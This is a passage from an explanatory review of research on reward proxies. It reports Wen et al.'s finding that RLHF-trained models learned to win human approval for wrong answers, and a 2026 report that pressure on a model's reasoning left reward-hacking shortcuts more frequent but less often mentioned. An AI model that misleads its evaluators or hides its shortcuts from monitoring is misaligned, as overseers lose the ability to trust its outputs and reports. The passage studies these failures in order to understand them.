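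Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. People had three minutes to judge answers about long passages, or ten minutes to judge computer programs. The team compared their verdicts before and after reinforcement learning with the known correct results. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely increased:

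| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after training, so the increase did not come from a careless few.

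In the programming task, the reward used in training correlated with human verdicts at 0.59. Different people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, but actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. By the usual test, the reward was a very good proxy for human judgement, and a better one than correctness itself. Researchers who took those verdicts as the target would have found only a modest error and recorded the rise in approval as progress.

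Stiennon's labellers could see the damage from heavy optimisation and their preference for the summaries fell, whereas Wen's evaluators often missed it and their approval rose. One likely reason is that a person can check a short summary against a short post, but has trouble checking an argument about a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Gold-model experiments are more relevant to the kind of failure Stiennon's labellers saw, because a falling gold score corresponds to a judge who notices the problem.

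The correct answers for the passages came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the experiment compared quick human judgements with more careful ones. This is unusually close to comparing what people choose with what they would approve of on reflection, and it does not show that human judgement is useless as a target. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the rewards used in training rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

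It is unclear how far these figures apply to current systems, because the models had 7 billion parameters and the study covered only two tasks. Wen and colleagues also did not test how the results would change with more or less capable evaluators. But work by Shapira and colleagues in 2026 supports the general concern, tracing sycophancy to labellers' own preferences.

### A measure that training itself changed

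A stand-in can also fail because training acts on it directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

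If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a drop of about 10%, although the total had risen by 26%.
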